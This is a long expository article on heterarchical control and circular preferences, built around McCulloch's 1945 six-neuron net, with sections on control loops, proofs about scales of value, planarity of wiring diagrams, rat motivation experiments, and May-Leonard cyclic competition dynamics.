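# Heterarchical control and circular preferences in neural circuits

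## What are reference signals, and what would it mean to rank them?

Heterarchical control is control by several regulating circuits that are not ranked under one chief circuit. The idea comes from the study of nerves. In 1945 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch argued in *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets* that a nervous system of six neurons can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that an animal with such a nervous system has no single scale of value and no highest good. Computer scientists, biologists and archaeologists have since adopted the word "heterarchy", often with a different meaning. People, animals and some machines pursue many goals at once. Whether these goals form a ranking, with minor ones serving major ones and something at the top that serves nothing further, depends on what it means for one goal to be "higher" than another. This is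 easiest to see in the simplest device that anyone credits with a goal.

### Loops and references

A control loop is a circuit that senses a quantity, compares it with a reference, and acts to reduce the difference. The reference is the value toward which the loop drives the quantity. Engineers also call it a setpoint, or a reference signal when it comes from another part of the system. A household thermostat senses the air temperature, compares it with the number on the dial, which is the reference, and switches the furnace on or off. If *r* is the reference and *s* the sensed temperature, the error is *e* = *r* − *s*, and the furnace runs while *e* is above zero. With the dial at 20 degrees and the room at 17, the error is 3, and the furnace runs until the room reaches 20.

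Such a loop keeps what it senses steady by varying what it does. If someone opens a window in January, the furnace burns for much longer, but the room stays near 20 degrees. A person or another circuit sets the value of *r* from outside the loop.

In a house with hot-water radiators, an inner loop measures the water temperature and adjusts the burner to keep the water at its reference. An outer loop measures the air temperature in the room and compares it with 20 degrees. Its output becomes the inner loop's reference instead of controlling the burner directly. For example, the reference might be 35 degrees plus 10 for every degree the room is below 20, so it is 65 when the room is at 17 and drops to 40 when the room reaches 19.5. If the gas pressure drops, the inner loop corrects for it before anyone in the room feels colder.

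Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn give a looser example in *Control hierarchy*, an entry in Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics (the general study of control in machines and organisms). An infrared sensor detects whether anyone is in the room and sets the thermostat higher if so and lower if not. The sensor is not strictly part of a second loop, because turning up the heat doesn't change the number of people it detects. But the example shows that setting a reference requires only that the state of one circuit change another circuit's target value. Designers can stack any number of such levels. The entry cites Aulin's law of requisite hierarchy, under which a system needs more levels the weaker each single loop is at absorbing disturbances. Every added level also brings noise and delay, so a designer who can strengthen one loop should do that before adding another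 on top.

### Ends and means

Heylighen and Joslyn describe a chain of goals in a living thing. To survive, a person must keep enough water in the body, which may require drinking a glass of water, which requires bringing the glass to the lips, which requires a steady hand. Every goal in this chain except survival is instrumental, meaning that the person has it because it serves another goal. A goal, or reference, is terminal if the person doesn't have it for the sake of another.

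A rough test of whether one end is pursued for the sake of another is to remove the further end, or secure it by other means, and see whether the pursuit continues. If a thirsty person drinks only to get water into the body, they should stop drinking once an intravenous drip supplies it. Survival seems to be the terminal end in this chain, though a person might also want to survive to see a grandchild married, which would add another link.

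According to Principia Cybernetica Web, the higher goals in such a chain "control the settings for the subsidiary goals". That phrase combines two claims, that the body's need for water adjusts how much the person drinks and that the person drinks for the sake of the water. Both are true of the glass of water and of the radiators, where the householder wants hot water only because it warms the room. But in some quite ordinary cases, what sets a reference is not what the reference is for.

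### What "higher" can mean

One activity dominates another if it prevents the other when circumstances call for both and only one can happen. The dominant activity usually also serves as the other's purpose and sets its goal, but it doesn't have to. When a smoke alarm goes off, a cook leaves the onions to deal with it, so dealing with the alarm dominates cooking. But nobody cooks for the sake of the alarm, and the alarm doesn't change the cook's goal, which is still golden onions.

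Suppose one car is following another on a motorway. The front car's cruise control holds its speed at 90 kilometres an hour. The rear car's system would hold 110 on an open road, but as the car closes the gap, the system lowers its own reference to 90. The state of one loop has changed the reference of another, so this is a reference-setting relation. The rear car does not travel at 90 so that the front car can, and neither loop stops the other from working.

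A means–end relation can also hold by itself. A is a means to B if someone pursues A because it brings about B. For example, a patient takes one tablet every morning to keep her blood pressure down. Her blood pressure on a given morning does not alter the dose, which her doctor fixed months ago. (If the doctor later changes the dose because of new readings, a slow reference-setting relation exists alongside the means–end one.) Taking the tablet and having normal blood pressure also never conflict, so neither goal overrides the other.

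The relations can even rank the same two goals in opposite orders. A driver stops for petrol because she wants to get to Leeds. Refuelling is a means to getting there, so by that measure getting to Leeds ranks higher. But when the tank is nearly empty, refuelling interrupts the journey, so a ranking based on which activity interrupts the other would put refuelling higher.

The three relations also require different evidence. An observer can test for dominance by arranging for two activities to be due at the same time and noting which one happens. To find out whether one loop sets another's reference, an experimenter has to change the state of the first loop and see whether the second starts defending a different value. The means–end relation concerns why an agent pursues something, and it is not obvious that either test can establish that.

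### Orders and circles

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Taller than" is transitive, but "beats" in rock, paper, scissors is not, because rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. Similarly, a preference is circular if, under constant conditions, someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. The conditions must be constant because a ranking can change without being circular. For example, someone may prefer coffee to tea at breakfast and tea to coffee at four o'clock. Circular preferences are one kind of intransitive preference. Milder kinds include choosing A over B and B over C but being indifferent between A and C.

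A scale of value assigns a number *v* to each option so that the option with the higher number always wins. No such scale can exist if choices form a circle, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. The first two choices require *v*(A) > *v*(B) and *v*(B) > *v*(C), so *v*(A) > *v*(C), and C can never win against A. Conversely, if a finite set of options has a clear winner in every pair and no circles, numbering the options from the bottom up gives a scale. Three options form three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of choice, of which six are rankings and two are circles. A subject who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a circle one time in four, so a circle seen only once is poor evidence of circular preferences.

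An arrangement is a hierarchy for a given relation if that relation never runs in a circle. A finite hierarchy therefore has at least one top, an item with nothing above it. If you start from any item and keep moving to one above it, you never return to an earlier item, so you must eventually reach a top. What counts as a top depends on the relation. For dominance, it is an activity that no other activity can interrupt. For reference-setting, it is a loop whose reference no other loop changes. A top is a terminal end only for the means–end relation. Because these three relations can differ within the same animal, each may have a different top.

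### The word "heterarchy"

"Hierarchy" at first described social bodies. The brain theorist Michael Arbib explains in *A Note on a Heterarchy of Values* that it meant an organisation in levels, where an official has complete control over everyone below him within his jurisdiction. McCulloch had the church in mind, and found two ideas in the word when people apply it to values. An organism lives for each end and does not regard it as a means to anything else, and each end may inhibit all the ends below it. Arbib notes that the dictionary defines "heterarchy" as "the rule of an alien", but McCulloch used it to mean circular dominance, in which ends he already took to be terminal inhibit one another in a circle.

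Around 1971, artificial intelligence researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began using the word "heterarchy" for a way of organising programs, though Patrick Winston admitted that the term was still "only vaguely defined". His *Heterarchy in the M.I.T. Robot* described a machine that looked at a pile of blocks through a camera and built a copy from spare parts. His group had first planned a row of programs under an executive, each doing its job and passing on the result. They could not make this work, because there were so many steps that even very good programs would seldom complete the whole job without an error. In the replacement, control could pass backwards. If one program found a region whose outline bent inwards, which often means that the camera has missed an edge, it alerted a second program, which proposed where the edge might lie. A third then inspected that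 small area closely and reported any likely edge to the program that had raised the alert.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert (1971) pointed out in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* that two procedures in a program often use each other as subprocedures, and then neither is properly a part of the other. In a program that reads arithmetic, for example, the procedure for sums calls the procedure for terms, which calls the procedure for sums again when it meets a bracket. This circle is closer to the means–end relation than McCulloch's is, because one procedure calls another to get a result it needs. On any one run, though, the calls form a chain with a first caller, and each call returns its result to the one before it. Likewise, people eat in order to work and work in order to eat, but no single meal is a means to itself.

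The archaeologist Carole Crumley introduced the word "heterarchy" to the social sciences in 1979, while studying Iron Age settlement in Burgundy. By her definition, elements form a heterarchy when they are unranked, or when they could be ranked in several ways depending on what the system requires. For example, one town may lead a region in trade and another in religion. This definition doesn't require a circular ranking, so the two ends of the driver at the petrol pump already form a heterarchy, because dominance ranks them one way and the means–end relation ranks them the other way.

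Definitions of heterarchy seem to vary more than Crumley suggests in her encyclopedia entry *Heterarchy*, which calls them "remarkably consistent across disciplines". *Heterarchy and the Urban* (2026), an article on cities and religion, credits McCulloch with showing that the brain re-ranks its values as circumstances change. But he was writing about preferences that form a circle while conditions stay constant, and a ranking that shifts with circumstances can still be consistent at every moment. The same article reports that the archaeologist Elizabeth Brumfiel counted five uses of the word among the contributors to one symposium. She concluded that the concept loses analytical precision as it becomes more useful.

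Current philosophy of biology uses the word "heterarchy" more narrowly. For Bechtel and Bich (2021), in *Grounding cognition*, a hierarchy of control is a pyramid with a single controller ultimately in charge, and a typical heterarchy is several controllers acting on the same mechanism with no controller above them all. This also doesn't require a circle, since two controllers side by side are enough. Bich and Bechtel (2022), in *Organization needs organization*, place heterarchy between a flat arrangement and a full hierarchy, and say it can still contain small hierarchies. Their example in *Autonomy and Heterarchy* (2026) is the control of glucose in mammals. Calling a brain a heterarchy could therefore mean that dominance in it runs in a circle, or that it has several controllers with no common superior, and evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other.

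It is easy to build control loops that set each other's references in a circle. Suppose a household has a thermostat and a fuel budget. When spending on gas exceeds the budget, the thermostat setting drops from 20 to 18°C. When the room has been cold for weeks, the budget goes up. Each loop now changes the other's reference, so tracing what sets each reference leads back to the starting loop, and the argument that guarantees a top no longer applies. A diagram of the two loops doesn't show whether the family saves money in order to stay warm, accepts the cold in order to save, or does both for the sake of something that neither loop senses. If control loops adjust each other in a circle, is any of them terminal?

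## What did McCulloch argue in 1945, and does the argument hold?

In a five-page paper published in June 1945, McCulloch asked what connections an animal needs in order to choose. He assumed that every loop in his net serves an end the animal values for its own sake, and he looked for a circle in how activities block one another. The paper has four small wiring diagrams and one reference, the 1943 article in which he and the logician Walter Pitts treated neurons as units of logic. Kay (2001), in *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*, recounts how McCulloch came to wiring diagrams through laboratory work. At Yale in the 1930s, he applied strychnine to small areas of the brains of cats and monkeys and recorded the electrical activity, which gave him maps from which he could deduce how the areas connect.

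### Purposes as closed circuits

A reflex, in the original sense, begins when something disturbs an organ outside the nervous system, such as a muscle. The disturbance travels inward along a nerve and returns to the same organ along a nervous path. Impulses enter the spinal cord at the back and leave at the front, so the circuit has a fixed direction, which physiologists called dromic. McCulloch named the whole circuit a drome. He complained that later writers had overlooked the circle because part of it lies outside the body. When someone reaches for a cup, the eyes guide the hand and the hand's movement changes what the eyes see, so part of the circuit runs through the space between the hand and the eyes.

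McCulloch thought that any purposive activity needs a closed circuit, or drome. A drome can either amplify or reduce a disturbance, so the term is broader than "control loop", and he never gives a drome a reference value. He called dromes that close entirely inside the brain endromes.

He then turned to choice, because a scientific theory of value has to start from something observable. An animal chooses when two acts are incompatible and it does one of them. Choosing requires two complete dromes and a connection through which the drome for the chosen act inhibits the other. He called this connection heterodromic because it leads from one drome to another. Without heterodromic connections, an animal's reflexes would operate independently.

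Under the 1943 article's rule, as restated in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (Dehghani, 2026), a neuron fires at the next moment if enough of its excitatory inputs are active now and none of its inhibitory inputs is. A single active inhibitory input therefore vetoes firing. Each drome then needs only two neurons. A sensory neuron fires when circumstances call for the act, and it excites a motor neuron that produces the act. If the sensory neuron of drome A also vetoes the motor neuron of drome B, each act occurs when circumstances call for it alone, but only A's act occurs when they call for both.

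### From nested circuits to a ring

In his third diagram, McCulloch extends this to a series of nested dromes, each dominating all those inside it. An observer would find that an animal wired this way prefers one goal to all others, ranks another below all others, and has transitive preferences throughout. McCulloch wrote that asserting such a hierarchy means asserting that values are magnitudes of a single kind, as lengths are. The diagram can also be drawn on a flat page without any lines crossing, and he took this to be true of every hierarchy.

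The fourth diagram has three dromes. A inhibits B, B inhibits C, and C inhibits A. An animal with this net, offered two of the three at a time, always takes A over B, B over C and C over A. When all three are on offer, its choice depends on timing. The three heterodromic connections form a ring that cuts across all three dromes rather than following any one of them, so McCulloch called it a diadrome. He could not draw the net flat without one line crossing another, and he called such a crossing a diallel. The simplest surface on which he could avoid the crossing was a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, where one line can pass through the hole while another goes round the outside.

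This net has six neurons. An animal with it would be "unpredictable from any theory founded on a scale of values" and would have no *summum bonum*, the highest good of moral philosophy. McCulloch denied that anything was wrong with such an animal. Because the same wiring produces the same choices every time, he saw a higher order of consistency in circular preferences that look inconsistent.

McCulloch explains diallels in his own text as "crossovers", but the word has misled some later readers because it comes from a Greek term for arguing in a circle. Von Goldammer, Paul and Newbury took it in that sense in *Heterarchy – Hierarchy* (2003), and concluded that physics cannot describe heterarchical processes and that no present-day computer can carry them out. But a net of six neurons, each of which either fires or doesn't, has at most 2⁶ = 64 states, and any computer can list what follows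 each of them.

### Ends without means

A "highest good" could mean the end a person chooses whenever ends conflict, or the end for whose sake a person pursues all the others. The older tradition meant the second. In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* (1948), McCulloch himself credits Thomas Aquinas with a hierarchy of values that extends from lowly creatures to God as the final cause, meaning the purpose of everything else.

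McCulloch's own net contains no such ladder of means and ends, straight or circular, because he took all three of its ends to be terminal. The circle is in which end dominates which. An animal that prefers drinking to eating, eating to sleeping and sleeping to drinking does not drink in order to eat. The net has no reference-setting either, since a veto stops an act without changing its goal.

If McCulloch's 1945 argument works, it rules out only a highest good that takes priority in every conflict. It cannot count as evidence about means and ends.

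### When a scale of value exists

McCulloch was right that circular preference rules out a scale of value, and the proof does not depend on neurons. Suppose an experimenter offers an animal some or all of the pairs from a finite set of options, under constant conditions, and the animal makes a definite choice each time. A scale of value for these choices exists exactly when they contain no cycle of any length. Dehghani proves both directions.

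The argument that rules out a scale for a circle of three also applies to longer cycles, because going once around any cycle would require an option's number to be greater than itself.

If there is no cycle, at least one option beat nothing. Otherwise, we could start at any option, move to one it beat, then to one that option beat, and so on forever. Because the set is finite, we would eventually return to an option we had already visited, which would be a cycle. We give the option that beat nothing the number 1 and remove it. The remaining options have no cycle either, so one of them beat nothing that is left. We give it the number 2 and continue until no options remain. If X beat Y, X could not be removed while Y was still in the set, so X has the higher number, and the numbers are therefore a scale of value.

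The numbers assigned to the options show only the order of preference, so a 4 does not mean that an option is worth twice as much as one with a 2. The proof also requires a finite set of options, which McCulloch assumed when he took an organism's ends to be finite in number.

If the experimenter has tested every pair, they only need to look for cycles of three. Suppose the shortest cycle had four or more members and began with X₁ chosen over X₂ and X₂ over X₃. The animal has also chosen between X₁ and X₃. If it chose X₃, these three options form a cycle. If it chose X₁, leaving out X₂ gives a shorter cycle. Both cases contradict the assumption that the original cycle was the shortest, so the shortest cycle must have three members.

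Without a scale, an observer also cannot predict choices that the animal has not yet made. If the animal has a scale and prefers A to B and B to C, the observer knows that it will prefer A to C. Otherwise the observer has to test every pair. Ten options make 45 pairs, and the choices can come out in about 35 trillion ways, of which only 3.6 million fit a ranking. In that sense, an animal whose preferences may be circular is richer than one with a scale, as McCulloch said.

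### How far the conclusion reaches

McCulloch drew too broad a conclusion from circular preference. He wrote that "for values there can be no common scale", and that one instance of circular preference would have been enough to deny that values are magnitudes of one kind. A single reliable circle among three options shows that one animal's choices among them have no scale, but that animal's other choices, and other animals' choices, may still have one.

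An animal can also lack a scale and still have a highest good. If a fourth drome, D, inhibited A, B and C, the circle among those three would still rule out a scale, but D would be the highest good because it would win every conflict. The six-neuron animal has no highest good only because its circle includes everything it can do.

It is even harder to infer the wiring from the choices. In his abstract, McCulloch states that a diadrome "corresponds" to circular preference, but a ring of inhibition is only one way of producing it. He gave a counterexample himself in *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, a paper he read in New York in 1952. He imagines three people who each prefer themselves to the neighbour on their right, and that neighbour to the one on their left. When two of them stand for election, the third has the deciding vote, and the results are circular even though each voter's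 ranking is consistent. A brain that combined three such rankings could also choose in a circle, even if the two acts in each pair inhibited each other equally and the wiring contained no one-way ring.

### Does a circle need a crossing?

Dehghani treats the theorem about scales as the lasting part of the argument and does not rely on McCulloch's separate claim about surfaces. That claim is that a hierarchy can always be drawn on a flat surface without lines crossing, but a circle of three cannot. Comparing the two nets gives some reason to doubt it. Both connect A with B, B with C, and A with C. As McCulloch pointed out in 1952, they differ only in whether A inhibits C or C inhibits A, and reversing that connection does not by itself make lines cross.

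If each drome is a separate loop that closes through its own part of the world, the three loops can sit at the corners of a triangle, with the inhibitory connections along its sides. No lines cross, and reversing one arrow gives the hierarchy on the same triangle. In McCulloch's drawings, the loops are nested, so a line between the outermost and the innermost has to cross the middle one. This crossing results only from the choice to nest the loops, and it occurs whichever way the line inhibits.

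His claim makes more sense if the dromes share their outer parts, since an animal has one body with which to sense and act. Let S stand for a sensory side common to all the loops and M for a common motor side, with a line from M to S representing the world, through which the animal's acts change what it senses. Call the sensory neurons *a*, *b* and *c* and the motor neurons *a′*, *b′* and *c′*. The net then has these lines:

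- S joins *a*, *b* and *c*, and M joins *a′*, *b′* and *c′* (six lines).
- Each sensory neuron joins its own motor neuron (three lines).
- M joins S through the world (one line).
- Three inhibitory lines run from sensory to motor neurons. In the circle they are *a*–*b′*, *b*–*c′* and *c*–*a′*. In the hierarchy, *a*–*c′* replaces *c*–*a′*.

Both nets have 8 points and 13 lines. Every line joins one of the points S, *a′*, *b′*, *c′* to one of the points M, *a*, *b*, *c*, so any closed path has an even number of lines, and at least four. If either net could be drawn on a page without crossings, its lines would divide the page into regions, each bordered by at least four lines. Each line borders at most two regions, so 13 lines could form at most six regions. But Euler's formula for drawings without crossings, points − lines + regions = 2, gives seven. So the ordinary three-level hierarchy and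 the circle both need a crossing.

The hierarchical net cannot be drawn on a plane without a crossing because S, *b′* and *c′* each have a line to M, *a* and *b*. This pattern, called K3,3, also appears in the unsolvable puzzle of supplying three houses with water, gas and electricity without letting any pipes cross. Either net can be drawn with only one crossing, so both fit on a torus.

McCulloch's claim holds if A is read as inhibiting C through B instead of directly. The sensory neuron *a* still blocks *b′*, but it also excites *b*, which blocks *c′*. When circumstances call for A and C but not B, the signal from *a* passes through *b* and stops C a moment later. B does not happen because *a* keeps blocking its motor neuron. No line has to bypass the middle loop, so the neurons can be placed in a row, *a′*, *a*, *b′*, *b*, *c′*, *c*, with S above the row and M below it. The whole hierarchy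 can then be drawn flat, however many levels are added to the row.

This kind of relay does not work for a circular preference. If a signal from *c* passed through *b* to stop A, it would also make *b* stop C. C therefore needs its own line to A. That line closes the row into a ring with S on one side and M on the other, so the line between S and M has to cross the ring.

| How the loops connect | Crossings in the three-level hierarchy | Crossings in the circle of three |
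|---|---|---|
| Separate loops | None | None |
| Shared S and M, direct inhibition | One | One |
| S and M merged into a single point | None | None |
| Shared S and M, inhibition relayed through the middle loop where possible | None | One |

McCulloch's Figures 3 and 4 are both right if the top loop in the nested diagram inhibits the lowest one by relay rather than directly. He does not say that it does, and his description of each drome dominating all those within it fits direct inhibition equally well. He may have meant "irreducible" to imply relay, since he makes the claim only for the irreducible net, but he does not define the term.

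Even on this reading, we can learn something from the crossing about how to wire six neurons, but rather little about value. Nerves run in three dimensions, where any net can avoid crossings. Even on a flat sheet, extra neurons can swap two signals *p* and *q* without their lines crossing. One stage produces a signal *x* that is on when exactly one of *p* and *q* is on. Combining *x* with *p* by the same rule gives *q*, and combining *x* with *q* gives *p*. An animal with a perfectly flat nervous system of more than six neurons could therefore also have circular preferences.

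Recent work on the topology of preference cycles does not return to McCulloch's torus. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026) builds surfaces from rankings, whereas McCulloch drew wiring on a surface. Pieces of the surface stand for the six strict rankings of three alternatives. Together they form a band with two edges, and each edge corresponds to one of the two possible cycles, A over B over C over A or the reverse. When cycles are legitimate, as in rock, paper, scissors, adding them to the band as two caps gives a sphere. If preferences must be transitive, however, either cycle implies every preference in both directions, so both amount to the same contradiction. Livson and colleagues then identify the two cycles with a twist and get a Klein bottle or a projective plane, surfaces on which clockwise and anticlockwise cannot be consistently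 distinguished. Their surfaces capture the difference between a circular preference and a contradictory one, which McCulloch cared about, but without reference to how anything is wired.

### Counting the circles

McCulloch ended the paper with an estimate of how many diadromes a brain could contain. For three, four, five, six and seven items he gives 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 crossings, producing 1, 4, 7, 15 and 31 diadromes. His general formula, for *d* crossings and *D* diadromes, is

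*D* = 2^(√(2*d* + ¼) − ½) − 1.

With *d* = 3, the square root is 2.5 and the formula gives 2² − 1 = 3, but his list has 4. All the other figures agree with the formula, so the 4 is probably a mistake.

The corrected series matches the number of circles created when one choice in a consistent ranking is reversed, so that the bottom option beats the top one. Every circle then runs from the top option through at least one of those in between to the bottom, and back to the top. With *n* options there are 2^(*n*−2) − 1 ways of picking the ones in between, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 for three to seven options. McCulloch presented his figures as the worst possible case, but if every circle of preference counts as a diadrome, the number can be higher. If five options are placed at the corners of a pentagon and each beats the next two clockwise, there are five circles of three options and five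 of four, already ten where he allows seven.

McCulloch estimated that the human brain has about 10¹⁰ neurons and concluded that it could have fewer than 10⁴²⁰⁰⁰ diadromes. The exact figure hardly matters, because he wanted to show that even human values, however complex, are open to finite analysis, which is true of any finite set of options.

### Rectangles and rats

None of this shows that any animal has circular preferences. In 1945 McCulloch said that experimental aesthetics, economics and the study of conditioned reflexes had all produced examples, but he didn't describe or cite any. He gave two in the 1952 paper.

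McCulloch reports that he found one circular preference himself, in experimental aesthetics, using paired comparisons of three rectangles divided into 2, 3 and 5 equal parts. He does not say who made the comparisons, how many times, or which rectangle was preferred to which. His other example comes from animal psychologists. He writes that they have found that if they keep "say, a hundred male rats" without food or mates for a set time, every rat will choose food over sex, sex over escaping a shock, and escaping a shock over food. He cites no study for this, and the word "say" makes it hard to tell whether he had a particular experiment in mind.

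Warden's *Animal Motivation* (1931) describes some candidates from the right period. In 1924, Moss gave white rats a choice between food and sex, and Tsai improved the technique the following year. Moss also put electric grills in the rats' way as an "opposing stimulus", to test a drive against the avoidance of shock. These experiments involve the right kinds of conflict, but Warden doesn't mention any circular preferences. His own laboratory used a standard obstacle and varied what lay behind it, to get comparable scores for hunger, thirst, sex and other drives. This method cannot reveal a circle, because it gives each drive a single score, and scores can always be ranked.

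Warden also distrusted direct choices between food and sex. The rat has to be both hungry and sexually deprived for such a test, and the two states may affect each other. Nobody could say how much starvation balances a given amount of sexual deprivation. The same objection applies to McCulloch's hundred rats, since a longer or shorter period of deprivation might change what they choose.

Later work goes against his claim that all the rats would prefer food to sex. *Male rats prefer sex to food after 6 days of food deprivation* (Sachs and Marsan, 1972) reports a test of thirty male rats selected for their performance in earlier sexual tests. The rats went without food for 0, 1, 2, 4 or 6 days, six rats to each period, and were then offered food and a receptive female together for up to half an hour. Most of the 24 hungry rats mated first. Only five ate before copulating, and only briefly,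 while two ate and did not copulate at all. Hunger did delay mating. Among rats that ejaculated twice, the average time before the first mount rose from about 9 seconds in the fed rats to about 100 seconds after six days without food. Eleven of the 19 hungry rats that ejaculated twice ate something after the first ejaculation and then resumed mating, so the activity that took priority also changed during the test.

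Results differ on whether male rats prefer food to sex. Sachs and Marsan cite a 1938 experiment by Stone and Ferguson in which male rats in a T-shaped maze chose food over a receptive female on 62% of trials, but thought the controls on deprivation were too poor for a clear interpretation. Neither result matches McCulloch's report of a hundred rats all choosing food. Later experimenters have looked for circular preferences with much better controls, but McCulloch's rat example is too poorly documented to count as evidence. The example also depends on all three preferences. If the rats prefer sex to food and the other two preferences are as he reported them, they rank sex first, avoiding shock second and food third, which is an ordinary scale of value.

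## What does a circuit do when its parts inhibit each other in a circle?

McCulloch's net has only six neurons, so a reader can work out its behaviour on paper. When circumstances call for two of the three acts, it chooses between them as he described. When circumstances call for all three, its behaviour depends on which neurons send the inhibition, and in one version the animal does nothing.

### The net step by step

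Let A be drinking, B eating and C sleeping. As before, each act has a sensory neuron (*a*, *b* or *c*) and a motor neuron (*a′*, *b′* or *c′*). The sensory neuron keeps firing as long as the offer lasts, and every signal takes one step to arrive.

In the version from the previous section, the sensory neurons do the inhibiting, and the animal always chooses one option from any pair. But if it finds water, food and a place to sleep all at once, each sensory neuron blocks a different motor neuron, so none of the three can fire. The animal stands still until one of the options goes away.

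If the motor neurons send the vetoes instead, an act blocks another only while it is under way. For pairs, the result is the same, except that both motor neurons may fire in the first step. With all three acts available, every motor neuron has constant excitation and one inhibitory input, so it is a NOT unit, which fires exactly when its inhibitor was silent one step earlier. Three NOT units in a ring have no steady state. If *a′* stayed on, *b′* would be off, so *c′* would be on and would turn *a′* off. If *a′* stayed off, *b′* would be on, so *c′* would be off and *a′* would turn on.

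The ring therefore keeps switching. While A is under way it blocks B, so nothing blocks C, and C starts. C then blocks A, which frees B, and B blocks C. Control always passes to the act that beats the current one. The full sequence is A alone, A with C, C alone, C with B, B alone, B with A, and then A alone again. These are six of the eight possible states. In the other two, the three motor neurons are all on or all off, and the net alternates between these two states if its neurons switch at exactly the same time. If one neuron is slightly faster than the others, the net enters the six-step sequence.

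| On offer | Sensory neurons send the vetoes | Motor neurons send the vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A |
| B and C | B | B |
| C and A | C | C |
| A, B and C | Nothing | A, C and B in turn, without end |

An observer who knew all three pairwise choices still could not predict what the animal would do when offered all three options. The choice is predictable in a three-level hierarchy, where A blocks both B and C, and B blocks C, because both ways of sending the vetoes lead to A.

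Such a ring keeps switching only if it has an odd number of members. In a ring of four, A and C can stay on while B and D stay off, or the reverse. Physiologists have considered odd rings as a possible source of rhythmic movement. According to *Thomas Graham Brown*, a historical review of research on the control of walking, Székely proposed that one-way rings with an odd number of inhibitory neurons could explain how salamanders walk.

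### Three competitors with graded activity

Under constant input, an on/off net must eventually either stop changing or repeat itself, because it has only finitely many states. If activity can take any value, a ring of three units can instead keep switching more and more slowly.

Robert May and Warren Leonard found this in 1975 in a model of three competing species. If *x*, *y* and *z* are the activities of A, B and C, their equations, as Barendregt and Thomas (2021), in *Heteroclinic cycling and extinction in May-Leonard models with demographic stochasticity*, give them, are

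d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x* − α*y* − β*z*)

d*y*/d*t* = *y*(1 − β*x* − *y* − α*z*)

d*z*/d*t* = *z*(1 − α*x* − β*y* − *z*).

Each activity would rise to 1 if it were alone. A inhibits B, B inhibits C and C inhibits A, each with strength β, and inhibition in the other direction has strength α. If α is below 1 and β is above 1, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A whenever only two of them are active.

In one of their simulations, Barendregt and Thomas use α = 0.8 and β = 1.3. When A is fully active and the other two are close to zero, the equations reduce to simple growth and decay. B shrinks at a rate of 1.3 − 1 = 0.3, and C grows at a rate of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 until it takes over from A. B then grows at 0.2 while A shrinks at 0.3, so B takes over next, followed by A. This is the same order as in the on/off ring.

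The cycle slows because these two rates differ. A took over from B, so B was near full activity when A's turn began. During a turn of length *T*, B shrinks by a factor of e^(0.3*T*). When C takes over, B grows back at a rate of only 0.2, so it needs 1.5*T* to make up the loss. Each turn therefore lasts about 1.5 times as long as the one before. If one turn lasts 10 units of time, the tenth turn after it lasts more than 570.

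In general, each turn lasts (β − 1)/(1 − α) times as long as the last, and this ratio is above 1 exactly when α + β is above 2. *Seasonal Forcing in Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Dynamics* (2026) gives the same threshold, with the system approaching an endless cycle of takeovers when α + β is above 2. When α + β is below 2, the system moves away from that cycle and settles with all three competitors active. With α = 0.6 and β = 1.3, each settles at 1/(1 + 0.6 + 1.3), or about a third of full activity. When α + β is exactly 2, the system cycles with a fixed period.

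Changing α from 0.8 to 0.6 doesn't change which one wins in any pair, but it replaces endless switching with a permanent three-way tie. Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989) use this model to make the general point that, with three species, what happens when at least one is missing no longer determines what happens when all are present.

### What noise changes

May and Leonard themselves called the behaviour biologically "nonsense". Animals come in whole numbers, so a population cannot shrink to a billionth of its normal size and then recover. Barendregt and Thomas confirmed this by adding random births and deaths to the model. Two of the three species soon died out, and the third eventually did too, unless competition was the only cause of death.

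Neurons don't have this problem, because a silent neuron can fire again. Barendregt and Thomas also modelled three pools of neurons that inhibit one another in a ring, based on a model of the feeding circuit of the sea slug *Aplysia*. Silent neurons in each pool occasionally become active spontaneously, at a low rate μ. This keeps the circuit cycling, with a finite average cycle length. For small pools and low μ, the average is about 3τ/(Ωμ), where Ω is the number of neurons in a pool and τ is a time constant. Each cycle includes three waits for the first neuron in the next pool to fire, and these waits are shorter in larger pools. In very large pools, the average depends only on μ.

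External noise also stops the slowdown, because it keeps the suppressed activities from getting too close to zero. *On designing heteroclinic networks from graphs* (2013) gives the average length of a turn under weak noise as about (1/λ) log(*h*/ζ), plus a term that stays bounded as the noise shrinks. Here λ is the growth rate of the next activity, ζ is the noise strength, and *h* is how close to full activity counts as a turn. With λ = 0.2, making the noise a thousand times weaker lengthens each turn by only about 35 units of time. Bakhtin (2007), in *Noisy heteroclinic networks*, proved that as the noise becomes very weak and time is rescaled to match, the system approaches one that jumps instantly from one state to the next along the paths of the noise-free system.

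In a ring of three, each state has only one way out, so weak noise determines how fast the circuit switches between states but does not change their order. Strong noise can stop the switching. *A hierarchical heteroclinic network* (2018) simulated a larger model, with cycles nested inside a cycle, and found that noise above a certain strength kept the system close to the point where all the competitors coexist.

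A small steady push has a similar effect to weak noise. *Limit Cycles in Competition Communities* (Gilpin, 1975) showed that three species that exclude one another in a circle settle into regular cycles if immigration or anything else prevents extinction. It also found that such cycles are more likely with an odd number of species, as in the rings of NOT units. In November 2026, *Discrete time crystals and heteroclinic switching in actively mode-locked semiconductor lasers* described a similar case in a model of a pulsed laser. In a simulation without noise, the pulses replace one another in turns that grow longer and longer. Weak effects that the model leaves out might restart the suppressed pulses and make the switching regular.

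### Winnerless competition and a hunting mollusc

Mikhail Rabinovich and his colleagues call this behaviour "winnerless competition" and proposed it as a way for nervous systems to process information. Afraimovich, Rabinovich and Varona (2004), in *Heteroclinic Contours in Neural Ensembles and the Winnerless Competition Principle*, define it by a closed chain of states. In each state, one neuron or group of neurons is active and the rest are nearly silent, and each state is unstable in the direction of the next. Each turn's length has some ratio to the length of the turn before. They proved that a circuit close to the chain stays close if the product of these ratios around the chain is more than 1. The inhibition therefore doesn't have to be equally strong all the way round.

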